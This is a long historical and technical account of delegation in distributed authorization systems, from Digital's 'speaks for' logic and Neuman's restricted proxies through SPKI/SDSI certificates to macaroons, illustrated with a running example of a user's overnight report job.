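*An architecture for practical delegation in a distributed system*, by Gasser and McDermott (1990), develops this part of the design. They claim that a user can end a delegation on demand, without trusted online servers, and that an attacker who takes over a delegated machine after that cannot continue in the user's name. This protection does not cover an attacker who is already in the machine while the user is logged in. The 1989 design assumes that users trust their systems while using them.

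Lampson and colleagues, who also worked at Digital, give a detailed version of the logout step. At login, Ana's key signs a long-lived delegation that is valid only with a countersignature from a temporary session key. The workstation holds the session key and uses it to issue countersignatures that last about 30 minutes, renewing them as needed. When Ana logs out, the workstation erases the session key. Within half an hour the last countersignature expires, and the long-lived delegation is useless to anyone who breaks into the workstation later.

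This protects Ana, but the authority for her overnight report also lapses soon after she logs out. Lampson and colleagues suggested solving this with a highly available server that would keep renewing credentials for long-running jobs until the user told it to stop, but they had not worked out the details.

### The "speaks for" logic

Lampson and colleagues also wanted to state exactly what a server may conclude from a set of certificates. Their logic uses a few expressions, in which A and B may be people, machines, programs or keys:

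- *A says s* means that A supports the statement s, which may be a request such as "read the sales file".
- *A ⇒ B*, read "A speaks for B", means that if A says something, the server may believe that B says it too. Ana's key speaks for Ana.
- *B | A*, read "B quoting A", covers what B claims that A says. B may be mistaken or lying.
- *B for A* means B acting on A's behalf, with A's authorization.
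- *A as R* means A acting in the role R, and so with less authority than A has in full.

The simplest way to pass on authority is a handoff. If Ana says that the report service speaks for her, the server treats the service's requests as hers. This is impersonation, because the server attributes those requests to Ana alone. The handoff also gives the service all of her authority, unless she hands off a role instead.

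Lampson and colleagues acknowledge that the handoff rule is too permissive in some cases. Every member of a group speaks for the group, so if the rule applied to groups without limits, any member could declare that an outsider speaks for the group, and the server would have to accept it. They therefore preferred to allow only some uses of the rule, but stated it in general form for simplicity.

The operator *for* expresses delegation and keeps the delegate's name. Wobber, Abadi and colleagues (1994), in *Authentication in the Taos Operating System*, state the rule in its simplest form: if A says that *B | A* speaks for *B for A*, the server may accept that statement. If Report and Transfer denote the two services, the storage server can evaluate the 3 a.m. request as follows.

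1. Ana says (Report | Ana ⇒ Report for Ana). She signed this certificate before going to bed.
2. By the delegation rule, Report | Ana ⇒ Report for Ana. Whatever the report service says while quoting Ana now counts as said on her behalf.
3. Report | Ana says (Transfer | (Report for Ana) ⇒ Transfer for (Report for Ana)). The report service signed this certificate when it engaged the transfer service.
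4. By line 2, *Report for Ana* says the same thing. The delegation rule then gives Transfer | (Report for Ana) ⇒ Transfer for (Report for Ana).
5. Transfer | (Report for Ana) says "read the sales file". This is the request that arrives.
6. Therefore Transfer for (Report for Ana) says "read the sales file".

The server also needs certificates showing that the keys on these messages belong to Ana and the two services. It then looks for a matching entry on the file's access list. An entry for Ana alone does not match, because services acting for Ana are not the same as Ana. The entry must have as many parties as the request, and each party in the request must speak for its counterpart in the entry. Ana could use groups in the entry, such as "approved transfer services for approved report services for Ana", to avoid naming every service.

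The original version of the logic also requires the delegate to accept the delegation. Lampson and colleagues explain that a delegate adds its own authority to the principal's and should not do so by accident. Quoting has a similar purpose. A transfer service with many customers has to state whose request it is making, which the compiler in Hardy's confused deputy story could not do. A badly written service could still quote Ana when Ben made the request. The server can store its whole proof in the audit log as a record of what it granted and why.

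### Restricted proxies

Clifford Neuman, who worked on the Kerberos login system, thought roles were too clumsy for everyday delegation because somebody would have to create a new role each time a user wanted to share a single file. He preferred to write the limits into the credential.

Neuman uses "proxy" to mean a token that lets its holder act with the rights of whoever granted it. A restricted proxy has conditions attached and consists of a certificate and a secret proxy key. The principal signs the certificate, which lists the restrictions and contains a key for checking that the delegate holds the matching proxy key. When the delegate makes a request, it sends the certificate and uses the proxy key to answer a challenge from the server.

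Anyone who has both the certificate and the proxy key may use a bearer proxy. It therefore requires proof of possession, unlike an ordinary bearer token, but the holder can still give the key away. A delegate proxy names the parties who may use it, and they have to prove their identity to the server.

The two kinds of proxy also pass along a chain differently. Suppose Ana gives the report service a bearer proxy for her sales folder that expires at six in the morning. The report service writes a certificate for a new proxy key, limited to one file and ten minutes, and signs it with the first proxy key. It gives the transfer service both certificates but only the new key, so the transfer service cannot use the wider permission. The storage server checks Ana's signature on the first certificate and the first proxy key's signature on the second, and applies the restrictions in both. The certificates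 show that someone added a hop, but neither has to name the report service.

With a delegate proxy, the report service signs the new certificate under its own identity, so the storage server can record the service's name. Neuman notes that only this method leaves an audit trail. With a bearer proxy, the server also cannot prove whether Ana or the report service used the proxy key, because Ana generates the key and could keep a copy.

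Neuman describes eight typical restrictions. Some limit who may use the proxy, by naming several people and requiring two of them to act together, or by requiring membership of certain groups. Others limit which servers may accept the proxy, or limit the delegate to certain files, certain operations on those files, or a certain amount of a resource, such as printer pages. Under an "accept-once" restriction, the server must refuse a second proxy with the same identifier. Each delegate in the chain may add restrictions but may not remove any.

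His most developed example is an electronic cheque. A customer signs a numbered delegate proxy that lets a shop transfer up to a stated amount from the customer's account. The shop endorses the cheque by adding a proxy for its own accounting server, which endorses it to the customer's accounting server. That server pays and records the number until the cheque expires, so that nobody can cash it twice. As with paper cheques, the shop needs some other way to recover the money if the account is empty.

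To answer the objection that restrictions depend on the application, Neuman standardised the container for them and left most of its contents open. One mechanism can therefore serve many applications, but the principal and the final server have to agree on what a file name or an operation means. A restriction protects Ana only if the storage server's software understands and enforces it.

Restricted proxies suit Ana's overnight job better than the 30-minute delegations do, because she can set the expiry time to six in the morning and log out. Cancelling a proxy early is harder. Neuman suggests changing the access rights of the person who granted it, but this affects every proxy that person has issued for the file. To stop the report service at midnight, Ana might have to give up her own access as well. Under the 30-minute scheme, each renewal request travels back up the chain, so cancelling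 the report service's authority also stops the transfer service within about half an hour.

### Whether the server sees the whole chain

All of these designs could give the storage server more than Ana's name, but they used the extra information differently. Gasser and McDermott wanted to authenticate every delegated system so that logs would record which systems took part in each access. In the 1989 Digital design, delegation required no change to access lists. A file's list could still name Ana or one of her roles, and the server could check her workstation's identity separately. Neuman's proxies also used the principal's existing rights, subject to the proxy's restrictions. Whether the server could identify the intermediaries depended on the choice between bearer and delegate proxies.

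Lampson and colleagues went furthest, because their access lists could make the decision depend on the whole chain. A company could let staff read salary records through its accounting program but not through a game on the same workstation. But somebody has to anticipate the acceptable chains. If the transfer service hands part of its work to a further service, the request has an extra party and no longer matches the old entry. Refusing the request may be what Ana wants, or it may leave her without a report in the morning.

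### What was built

The "speaks for" system ran at Digital's Systems Research Center, where by 1992 it was the default authentication system for 50 researchers. Checking a new certificate took about 15 milliseconds on the machines of the time, and servers cached the results. The 1992 version could carry out delegations, but it did not accept compound names such as "Report for Ana" on access lists, so file owners could not yet write the rules about whole chains that the theory allowed. Wobber and colleagues later reported that the system reduced compound identities to simple names for existing applications, using rules they called "somewhat ad hoc".

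Digital intended its wider security architecture for its entire product line. In 1989, Gasser and colleagues reported that "little implementation has begun", although they had written functional specifications. Some of the same engineers applied for a patent in September 1990. In it, Gasser, Goldstein and colleagues describe passing authorization from one party to another through session encryption keys. Neuman treats Sollins's scheme as a proposal and mentions no working version.

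Neuman's design could reach users through Kerberos, which was widely used. In *Technical Report Available*, a message to the Kerberos mailing list, Neuman (1991) explained that a new field in version 5 was intended for restricted proxies. The field holds restrictions on a ticket, the credential that Kerberos issues. By 1993 a beta release supported restricted proxies, and his group at the University of Southern California was building authorization and accounting services on them.

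Kerberos limited each proxy to one server because it used shared secret keys rather than public ones. A delegate who needed several servers could instead receive a proxy for the central Kerberos service and request more proxies from it, but delegation then depended on an online service again.

The Open Software Foundation, an industry group, was also using restricted proxies in its Distributed Computing Environment, a software package for networks of computers from different makers. It first used them to carry a signed list of the groups a user belonged to. Delegation was still at the planning stage in 1993.

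## SPKI and SDSI certificates, 1996 to 2001

In Digital's design, a server needed a certificate to link the key that signed a request to a name, and an access list to link that name to a permission. In the mid-1990s, two groups of researchers tried to avoid worldwide names, one by making names local and the other by giving permissions directly to keys.

Butler Lampson, one of the designers of the "speaks for" logic, and Ron Rivest of MIT proposed the Simple Distributed Security Infrastructure (SDSI, pronounced "sudsy") in 1996. Carl Ellison, Bill Frantz and others were developing the Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI) at the same time. According to *Certificate chain discovery in SPKI/SDSI* (Clarke, Elien and colleagues, 2001), both groups thought X.509 was too complex and not flexible or powerful enough. They merged their designs in 1997. Ellison and colleagues explained the result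 in *SPKI Certificate Theory* (RFC 2693) in September 1999. Their working group was part of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops Internet standards, but RFC 2693 has only experimental status.

### The complaint about names

X.509 was meant to serve a worldwide directory, which needed a unique name for every person and machine. Ellison and colleagues doubted that this directory would ever exist, because organisations treat their lists of staff and customers as valuable or confidential. Their extreme example was the CIA, which was unlikely to publish a list of its agents. Too many bodies were also assigning names under their own rules.

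Even with a complete directory, a server could not have determined what the holder of a name was allowed to do. When people dealt mostly with others they had met, they could connect a name to what they already knew about the person, but on the Internet many requests come from strangers. A worldwide database of facts about everyone could supply this information, but it would be a massive violation of privacy.

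Unique names also lead to mistakes. A clerk who searches a long directory for Ben Smith will probably look at the familiar part of each entry and skip the string of characters that distinguishes one Ben Smith from another. An attacker with the same name can exploit this.

One existing solution was to add a second certificate that tied a permission to a name. The server then had to trust two issuers, one that linked the key to the name and one that linked the name to the permission, and an attacker who subverted either could gain access. If the issuers used different naming schemes, somebody also had to match the names, perhaps by guessing.

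An SPKI authorization certificate ties the permission to the key, so the server needs to trust only one issuer. Investigators who later want to know who holds the key can consult a separate record. That record has to satisfy lawyers, but an attacker who falsifies it gains no access to the files.

Ellison and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a firewall that protects computers at the US Department of Defense. If the firewall worked with names, it would need an enormous list of authorized people and rules about who could edit each part of it, since an Army officer should not decide on access for the Navy. With authorization certificates, the list needs only one entry, which gives the Secretary of Defense's key all access and the right to delegate it. The Secretary signs certificates for subordinates, who sign narrower ones for theirs, until an enlisted man receives permission to use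 one protocol, without the right to delegate it. The firewall could be a sealed, palm-sized device, and nobody would have to update it when staff changed.

### Local names

People still find names easier to handle than keys, so the merged system kept SDSI's local names. Every public key has its own set of names, which only the holder of that key can define. Ana might define "reports" as the key of her report service, while Ben uses "reports" for something else. (SPKI documents call the key itself a "principal". Elsewhere in this account, the principal is still the person or body for whom somebody acts.)

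Names can also build on one another. If George defines "fred" as Fred's key, and Fred defines "sam", George can write "fred sam" for whoever Fred calls "sam". Anyone else can use the name by putting George's public key in front of it. That key is globally unique, so the full name is too, without a central directory.

A name certificate has four parts: the issuer's key K, the name A, a subject S and the dates when it is valid. The subject may be a key or another name. Clarke and colleagues treat the value of a name as a set of keys, so that a valid name certificate establishes

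keys(K A) ⊇ keys(S).

Every key that S covers is also covered by the name A in K's namespace. That name can cover other keys too, so further certificates add to the set. If Ana signs two certificates for "auditors", each with a different key, the group has two members. No certificate can remove a key from a group, so to remove an auditor, Ana has to let the auditor's certificate expire or arrange for it to fail a validity test.

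For a longer name, such as "K A B", the server finds every key that A refers to in K's name space, then every key that B refers to in the name spaces of those keys. Granting permissions to names saves work when keys change. If Ana has given permissions to "reports" and the report service replaces its key, she signs one new name certificate and leaves the permissions alone.

### The 5-tuple and the reduction rule

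To decide on a request, a server first checks the signatures on the certificates. It then converts each authorization certificate into a 5-tuple, a record with five fields:

1. The issuer is the key that grants the permission. For an entry on the server's own access list, this field contains the word "Self".
2. The subject is the key, name or group of keys that receives the permission.
3. The delegation bit is true if the subject may pass the permission on, and false otherwise.
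4. The authorization describes the permitted actions.
5. The validity field gives the start and end dates.

After replacing names with keys, the server combines the tuples in pairs. Ellison and colleagues give the reduction rule. From

(I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁) and (I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂)

the server may derive

(I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂)

if S₁ = I₂ and D₁ is true, and if neither intersection is empty. The first condition means that the party who received the first permission must have issued the second. D₁ must be true because that party needed the right to pass the permission on.

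The intersection of two date ranges runs from the later start date to the earlier end date. If the resulting start date is after the end date, the reduction fails.

Permissions require more care, because the server's software must intersect them using a rule that does not depend on their meaning. An SPKI permission is a list in which each added item restricts access further. The permission (ftp ftp.clark.net) might allow full access to every directory on one file server, and (ftp ftp.clark.net /pub/cme) only to one directory. The software compares two lists item by item. If the shorter list matches the start of the longer one, the longer list is the intersection.

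Special forms cover sets of values, ranges, and all strings with a given prefix. *A Note On SPKI's Authorisation Syntax* gives an example in which a single expression stands for four permissions by combining two units, finance and personnel, with two operations on income records, reading and writing. Each application's developer still chooses the items and their order, and issuers must follow that order.

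Ellison and colleagues did not expect everyone to switch to SPKI immediately, so they also explained how to convert X.509 certificates and those from PGP, an email encryption program, into tuples that the computation can use.

### Ana's chain

Suppose Ana's job now lasts several weeks. The storage server's list gives her key full access to everything under /ana/ for the year. She signs a certificate for the report service, and the report service signs one for the transfer service.

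| | Issuer | Subject | Delegation | Authorization | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server's list | Self | Ana's key | true | everything in /ana/ | 1 January to 31 December |
| Ana's certificate | Ana's key | report service's key | true | read /ana/sales/ | 1 to 31 March |
| Report service's certificate | report service's key | transfer service's key | false | read /ana/sales/totals.csv | 10 March to 10 April |

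In SPKI's notation, the three permissions could be `(file (* prefix /ana/))`, `(file (* prefix /ana/sales/) read)` and `(file /ana/sales/totals.csv read)`. The transfer service signs its request with its own key and sends it with the two certificates. The server then reduces the chain in two steps.

1. It combines its own list entry with Ana's certificate. Ana's key is the subject of one and the issuer of the other, and the entry allows delegation. The result is (Self, report service's key, true, read /ana/sales/, 1 to 31 March).
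2. It combines that result with the report service's certificate. The keys match again, and Ana allowed delegation. The result is (Self, transfer service's key, false, read /ana/sales/totals.csv, 10 to 31 March).

The transfer service may therefore read one file from 10 to 31 March. The report service set an expiry date of 10 April in its certificate, but its own authority ended on 31 March, so a request on 2 April fails. The transfer service cannot delegate further because the delegation bit in the last certificate is false.

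Suppose Ana had set her delegation bit to false. Step 1 still works, and the report service can read the sales folder itself. Step 2 fails because D₁ is false. The server has no tuple that leads from "Self" to the transfer service's key, so it refuses the request, even though every signature is genuine.

The final tuple contains the transfer service's key but not the report service's or Ana's. In April, Ana can find out who brought in the transfer service only if the server kept the certificates as well as the result. The certificates contain keys, so she also needs another record that matches keys to companies.

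### The debate over depth

Members of the working group disagreed about how much control an issuer should have over further hops.

Some people working on SPKI wanted no controls on delegation, because a ban could be evaded and might encourage people to share keys. A report service that may read the folder but may not delegate can still lend its private key to the transfer service, or run a program that signs whatever requests the transfer service sends it.

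Others wanted a simple yes or no on whether a permission could be passed on. In their example, the US Commerce Department had a key for declaring encryption software exportable and let manufacturers make that declaration themselves. The department would want a legal agreement with each manufacturer before issuing it a certificate. If manufacturers could pass the permission on, they could give it to companies that had no such agreement.

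The original SPKI design used a number, the maximum count of further hops. Its supporters wanted to keep a permission from spreading too far.

The group chose a yes-or-no setting for further delegation instead of a numeric limit. Ellison and colleagues explain that issuers cannot predict the right number. Ana might allow one hop beyond the report service, but the transfer service might need another because it creates a temporary key for one of its machines. A number also limits only the length of a chain, so with a limit of one hop, the report service could still sign certificates for a thousand transfer services.

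The argument for no control was harder to answer, and Ellison and colleagues conceded that it "has logical appeal". They assumed that users would value their private keys too much to lend them, or would keep them in hardware that prevents copying. Neither precaution stops a keyholder from signing requests for somebody else. They suggested that a lack of network connections might hinder this, but services like Ana's are online all night.

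The group also considered letting someone delegate a permission without being able to use it. They dropped the idea because a delegator could create a second key and grant it the permission.

A service can use local names to get around the delegation bit. Suppose Ana grants access to a name that the report service defines, such as its "night-jobs", and sets the bit to false. The report service can still let the transfer service in by signing a name certificate that adds the transfer service's key to "night-jobs". Ellison and colleagues point this out and consider it useful, because the owner of a carefully guarded long-term key can then switch to new working keys without asking for new permissions. If Ana wants to prevent further hops, she must grant the permission to the report service's key rather than to a name that the service controls.

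### Validity tests and revocation lists

A certificate can have start and end dates and can also require an online test. The issuer must specify in the certificate whose key will sign the test results. SPKI allows for revocation lists, "revalidations", which confirm that a certificate is still good for a stated period, and one-time revalidations. For a one-time revalidation, the applicant sends a random number and receives a signed answer that contains the number and is good for only one decision.

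Early revocation lists worked like the books of bad cheque numbers that supermarkets once kept at the checkout. The issuer could publish a new list at any time, and it replaced the old one wherever it arrived. Two servers could therefore make opposite decisions about the same certificate at the same time. An attacker could also keep a revoked certificate working by tampering with the network to stop the new list from reaching a server, without breaking any codes. Ellison and colleagues compared such lists to "wandering anti-matter" and ruled them out.

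Under SPKI's rules, every revocation list has start and end dates, and the periods of successive lists cannot overlap. If a certificate depends on a list, the server must refuse the certificate unless the server has a valid list. Suppose that Ana's certificate depends on a list that comes out every Monday. An attacker who blocks delivery can stop the report service from working but cannot prolong cancelled authority. But if Ana discovers on Tuesday that the report service is misusing her files, she has to wait until the following Monday for a cancellation to take effect, because no new list can take effect before the current one expires. The cancellation will also stop the transfer service, because its chain includes Ana's certificate.

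The issuer therefore has to decide how long it is willing to let others rely on a statement it already knows to be false. A shorter interval reduces the possible loss but requires more frequent lists. The issuer can also use short-lived certificates and keep replacing them. This always takes fewer signature checks than a certificate with an online test, and sometimes less network traffic.

Rivest questioned the arrangement, arguing that in commerce the party that accepts a certificate takes the risk and so should decide, instead of the issuer, how recent the evidence has to be. Ellison and colleagues thought the idea deserved more consideration but left it out of the design. In Ana's case, both she and the server's operator could lose from a bad decision.

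SPKI has no way to declare that a key is bad. Instead, issuers stop granting permissions to that key and grant them to another. For emergencies, Ellison and colleagues suggest that users hire a 24-hour service that could cancel a key after a phone call but could not create a new one. A thief who broke into the service could therefore lock a user out of her files but not read them.

### Threshold subjects

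An issuer can also require several keyholders to act together by using a threshold subject, which lists N subjects, of which K must agree. They show their agreement by delegating the permission to the same key. This is similar to appointing attorneys who must act jointly.

For example, the storage server's access list might grant any two of three directors, acting together, access to a company folder. A certificate from only one director gives the report service no access. If two directors each sign one, the server intersects the certificates, and the report service receives only the permissions that both granted, for the dates that both allowed.

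Ellison and colleagues recommend threshold subjects mainly for protecting the keys at the start of every chain. In their example, the access list contains seven keys. Any three together can grant ordinary permissions, but editing the list requires five. If a thief steals one key, the holders of the others can vote to remove it and add a replacement. The keys can use different signature algorithms, so that a weakness in one algorithm does not expose all seven.

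### Finding the right certificates

In SPKI, the party making a request has to find the certificates that support it and present them in order. This is easy in Ana's chain because the report service receives her certificate, adds its own, and sends both to the transfer service.

Groups make the search harder. Clarke and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks for a protected resource and learns that only members of group G₁, G₂ or G₃ may access it. Among her certificates she finds one that makes every member of group H a member of G₂, and another that puts her own key in H. Together the two certificates prove that she is allowed access. With hundreds of certificates, and names defined in terms of other names, she would need a program to find the right ones.

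The algorithm of Clarke and colleagues first treats each name certificate as a rule for replacing a name with its definition, and combines these rules until no new ones appear. It can then replace the names in the authorization certificates with keys and search for a chain from the server's list to Alice's key.

A program that substitutes definitions carelessly might never finish. If Alice defines "friends" to include "friends friends", meaning the friends of her friends, the program will produce longer and longer names. It can avoid this by substituting a definition only once it has been resolved to a key, so that every substitution shortens the name.

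This also limits the number of steps. With n certificates and a longest subject of length l, each subject has at most l possible endings, and at most about n different keys can appear in front of each ending. The certificates can therefore produce about n²l different rules. Each rule can combine with at most about n others, so the worst case takes on the order of n³l steps. For a hundred certificates with subjects of length three, that is about three million steps.

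In his master's thesis, *SPKI/SDSI HTTP Server / Certificate Chain Discovery in SPKI/SDSI*, Clarke (2001) reports that separating names from permissions made the chain discovery method faster than Jean-Emile Elien's earlier one by a factor of n. He expected the running time in practice to grow only in proportion to the number of certificates and the length of the longest subject.

Clarke and colleagues cite PolicyMaker, an earlier system with a more flexible policy language. No algorithm can answer every authorization question in PolicyMaker, and the problem remains intractable under several natural restrictions. SPKI/SDSI avoids this difficulty because its certificates can express less.

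Clarke and a fellow student, Andrew Maywah, tried out the system on the web with the Netscape browser and the Apache web server, and demonstrated it successfully to several groups at MIT. When a user asked for a protected page, the server replied with the page's access list. The browser searched the user's certificates and sent back a signed request with the chain it had found. The server checked the request and the chain, then returned either the page or an error message. This leaves the search to the user's computer, but it also shows the access list to anyone who asks for the page.

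All this assumes that Alice has the certificates she needs, but the one that places group H inside G₂ might be on a computer she has never contacted. In *Distributed certificate-chain discovery in SPKI/SDSI* (2005), Schwoon, Wang and colleagues studied how to find certificates held in different places, a problem they said earlier work had not addressed. Li, Winsborough and Mitchell developed a search that works from a particular goal, for a richer language that can also express SDSI names.

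### What the certificates mean

The reduction rule defines what a server computes, but it does not show whether the results match what the issuers meant. Halpern and van der Meyden tried to answer that question in *A logical reconstruction of SPKI* by giving certificates a meaning in formal logic. In their logic, the certificates issued so far determine which keys each name covers at a given moment, and which keys may perform or delegate each action. Every permission must follow from a certificate. Halpern and van der Meyden then compared the logic's conclusions with those of SPKI's rules.

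Everything a server can derive by reduction is true in the logic. Conversely, three rules are enough to decide whether a given key may perform a given action at a given moment. The first is the rule for combining permissions given above. The other two replace names with keys, one in name certificates and the other in authorization certificates. Halpern and van der Meyden had to work out these two from the discussion in RFC 2693, which does not state them as rules.

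The same three rules cannot derive some broader conclusions. Suppose that Ana signs a certificate for the report service covering 1 and 2 March, and an otherwise identical one for 3 and 4 March. The service has access from 1 to 4 March, but the rules cannot derive this in one step because they can intersect periods but not join them. This does not affect a server deciding on a request on 3 March. It does matter when reduction is used to replace a long chain with one summary certificate so that later servers have less to check, which Ellison and colleagues also intended. Halpern and van der Meyden added rules for joining periods and permissions and for handling names more generally. With these rules, reduction yields every valid conclusion, as long as there are many more possible keys than the certificates at hand could mention, which is true of any secure system.

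Halpern and van der Meyden also showed that SPKI can handle revocation without a "nonmonotonic" logic, in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions. Other researchers had suggested that revocation required such a logic, which is much harder to work with. In SPKI, the server ignores a revocable certificate until it has a current revocation list that omits the certificate, so an additional list can only add to what the server may conclude. This depends on the rule against overlapping lists. RFC 2693 does not specify what a server should do if an issuer breaks that rule and two current lists disagree. The rules do allow an issuer to suspend a certificate temporarily by putting it on one list and leaving it off the next.

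RFC 2693 also does not specify what happens if Ana signs two certificates that differ only in the delegation bit. Halpern and van der Meyden give precedence to the one that allows delegation, since the report service will naturally present whichever certificate gives it more authority. Ana therefore cannot take back the right to delegate by signing a new certificate with the bit set to false. She has to cancel the old one or wait for it to expire.

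Their analysis leaves out threshold subjects and treats permissions as plain sets of actions. Using plain sets avoids a flaw that Howell and Kotz had found in SPKI's notation, which cannot express the intersection of some pairs of permissions.

The logic and the rules also differ about the past. A certificate's start date can be earlier than the day it was signed, and the tuple does not record the day of signing. This does not affect a server that decides on a request as it arrives, because nobody can present a certificate that does not exist yet. But suppose the transfer service obtained Ana's file on 12 March through a fault in the server, and the report service signed its certificate on 20 March with a start date of 10 March. An auditor who reduced the chain in April would find that the transfer service had permission on 12 March. To discover otherwise, the auditor would need a record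 of which certificates the server received with the request.

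## Why SPKI found few users, and how its idea returned in newer tokens

SPKI never became an Internet standard. RFC 2693 explained how the certificates worked, but the specification of their exact structure and a companion document of examples remained drafts. The Internet Engineering Task Force eventually closed the working group. In June 2003, Stefan Mink asked on a cryptography mailing list why the work had stopped. Carl Ellison (2003), in *SDSI/SPKI background*, replied that the group had gone on to use SPKI in products and research. He took the blame for the unpublished draft, but added that standards writing is "fundamentally boring" and that the group's members were not standards writers.

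### Who used SPKI

Ellison kept a list of implementations on his web page, *SPKI/SDSI Certificates*. The most prominent was eSpeak, a Hewlett-Packard product for connecting programs over a network, which used SPKI certificates to specify and delegate access. SILC, a secure chat project, used them alongside X.509 and PGP certificates. The list also included code from MIT, an open-source security library called CDSA, and a thesis by Per Harald Myrvang with a large body of code. UPnP Security, a scheme for controlling devices on a home network, appears to have used an XML version of SPKI certificates.

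These projects show that SPKI worked in practice, but several were research code, and the list doesn't indicate how many people used them. The list was also incomplete, since Ellison knew of a few implementations that nobody had publicized.

Most of the products he had seen could not have read one another's certificates. In *closed systems* (2003), another message to the mailing list, he explained that vendors followed RFC 2693 faithfully but took shortcuts with the certificate structure. This caused no trouble, because each system usually had only one vendor. But the shortcuts also meant that a new product could not use certificates that people already held.

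### Explanations for the low uptake

X.509 had a head start because browsers and web servers already used its certificates to secure connections. For their MIT demonstration, Clarke and Maywah had to give the browser a way to find and send SPKI chains. A company that wanted its customers to use SPKI would have had to supply similar software to all of them. This probably put companies off, though this is an inference.

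Ellison attributed SPKI's small number of users to hostility from the companies that sold X.509 certificates. He thought they were hostile because their business was tying names to keys, and SPKI's designers considered a worldwide naming system a waste of time and energy. SPKI also gave these companies little to sell instead, because it was a component for other products. Ellison was not a neutral judge of his competitors, and their hostility does not explain why companies that wrote all their own software rarely chose SPKI.

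Developers also had to define the permissions for each application, and without a common structure they had less reason to write shared tools. In a later message, Ellison (2003) agreed with Mink that an open standard might have encouraged people to write a certificate viewer or a service for finding chains. But newer tokens also left developers to define permissions, and some companies adopted them anyway.

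Critics of SPKI still cited the worst-case cost of finding chains in 2014, but a simple chain like Ana's needs no search.

A better explanation is that most companies did not need certificates, because they controlled both the server and the system that issued permissions. Ellison pointed out that anything a certificate can do, a protected list on the server or an online service can do too, so a designer needs a reason to choose certificates. One reason is that a server can still check them when it has lost contact with the issuer, although it may then accept a permission that the issuer has just cancelled. A company with a reliable connection between its own machines has little reason to take that risk.

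*API Tokens* (2021), a survey by the cloud hosting company Fly.io, supports this explanation. It recommends that most applications give each user a long random string as a token and look up the user's permissions in a database. An application's operator can cancel a token by deleting its entry, and developers need no special cryptography. The survey is one engineer's opinion, but the engineer was designing a permission system and had looked at ten alternatives.

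Some users did need to share things across companies. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of someone who wants to email a link to a private photo so that only members of a group at an unrelated service can open it. This was possible only if one company ran everything or if the two companies had built a special connection, as Dropbox and Facebook had. Birgisson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, blamed the low uptake of public-key certificates on the need for revocation systems, the computation the cryptography required, and the use of long-lived public keys, which let services link a person's activities. They did not test these explanations, and they were proposing an alternative to such certificates.

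Like SPKI, PolicyMaker and its simpler successor, KeyNote, gave permissions directly to keys and let the holders delegate them, but they used different policy languages. Ellison recommended both to Mink as alternatives. By 2014, according to Birgisson and colleagues, such systems had seen little use in cloud services. Since designs with different languages had much the same result, the details of SPKI's notation were probably not the main problem.

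### How macaroons work

Birgisson and colleagues designed credentials called macaroons to keep SPKI's flexible delegation but be as easy to use as the cookies that websites store in browsers. They admitted that macaroons' only real advantages over SPKI were efficiency and ease of adoption.

A macaroon is a token with a list of conditions, called caveats. Anyone who holds it can add another caveat before passing it on. The server accepts a request only if it satisfies every caveat, so adding one can only narrow the token's authority.

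To prevent tampering, macaroons use HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short code called a tag. Only someone with the key can compute the correct tag, and nobody can work out the key from the tag. In a macaroon, each tag is the key used to compute the next tag.

In Ana's case, the storage server has a secret root key K. When Ana logs in, it creates a random identifier N and computes the first tag from K and N. It then adds a caveat that limits her to her own files. Ana adds a caveat for the report service, and the report service adds one for the transfer service:

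s₀ = HMAC(K, N)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only files in /ana/")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only read /ana/sales/, until 06:00")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "only totals.csv, until 03:10")

The transfer service receives N, the three caveats in readable form, and only the last tag, s₃. At three in the morning it sends them to the storage server. The server starts with K, recomputes the chain, and compares the result with s₃. If they match, it checks the request against each caveat.

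The transfer service can add a fourth caveat by using s₃ as a key, but it cannot remove the third. If it deletes the text of the third caveat and sends s₃, the server will compute s₂, which does not match. It would have to send s₂, but s₂ was the HMAC key that produced s₃, and the key cannot be recovered from the output. Adding "until 09:00" would not help either, because the earlier time limits still apply.

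The report service still has s₂, however, so it could give it to the transfer service with the shorter list of caveats. The macaroon limits the transfer service only if the report service doesn't share the wider version. The server also can't tell who added which caveat. Neuman's bearer proxies had the same weakness. Birgisson and colleagues cite his 1993 paper as an earlier design that chained restrictions with secret keys.

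A macaroon is a bearer token, so nothing in the basic design prevents a holder from passing it on again. To limit who can use it, someone has to add a caveat about the caller, such as a network address or a key that the caller must prove it holds.

The server's software must also treat every caveat as a restriction. *API Tokens* warns that developers can accidentally create caveats that expand authority. Suppose the storage server looks up permissions for whatever user name it finds in a caveat. Ben could then add "user = Ana" to his own macaroon and gain access to her files, and the tags would still be correct.

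### Third-party caveats

The storage server can check the conditions described so far by itself. Birgisson and colleagues considered their main innovation to be the third-party caveat, which requires proof from another service and has no counterpart in Neuman's scheme.

Suppose the report service wants Ana's company to confirm that the transfer service is still an approved contractor.

1. The report service chooses a new secret key, R. It encrypts R and the condition "caller is an approved contractor" so that only the company's login service can read them. It also encrypts R with the macaroon's current tag, so that the storage server can recover it. It adds both encrypted messages to the macaroon as a caveat and computes a new tag.
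2. The transfer service sends the first encrypted message to the login service. The login service decrypts it and checks the condition.
3. If the condition holds, the login service issues a second macaroon, called a discharge, whose chain of tags starts from R. It can add caveats of its own, such as an expiry time one minute later.
4. The transfer service ties the discharge to the original macaroon by hashing their tags together and sends both to the storage server. Without this step, a dishonest server could reuse a discharge that somebody sent it by mistake.
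5. The storage server recomputes the first chain. When it reaches the third-party caveat, it uses the tag at that point to recover R, and then checks the discharge.

The storage server needs no relationship with the login service or information about it. The arrangement also allows revocation. If Ana's company ends the contract, the login service stops issuing discharges, and the transfer service loses access when the last one expires. But the login service must be online whenever the transfer service needs a new discharge.

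*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) defines what it means for a macaroon to be secure and analyses several ways of building one. According to Birgisson and colleagues, López-Alt's proofs showed that the encryption of messages in third-party caveats must detect tampering as well as hide the contents.

### Speed

Birgisson and colleagues timed cryptographic operations on a 2.33 GHz server processor. Computing an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds. With RSA, a common signature method, and 1,024-bit keys, checking a signature took 27 microseconds and making one took 458. Generating a key pair took 54,000 microseconds, so one processor core could generate at most 18 pairs a second.

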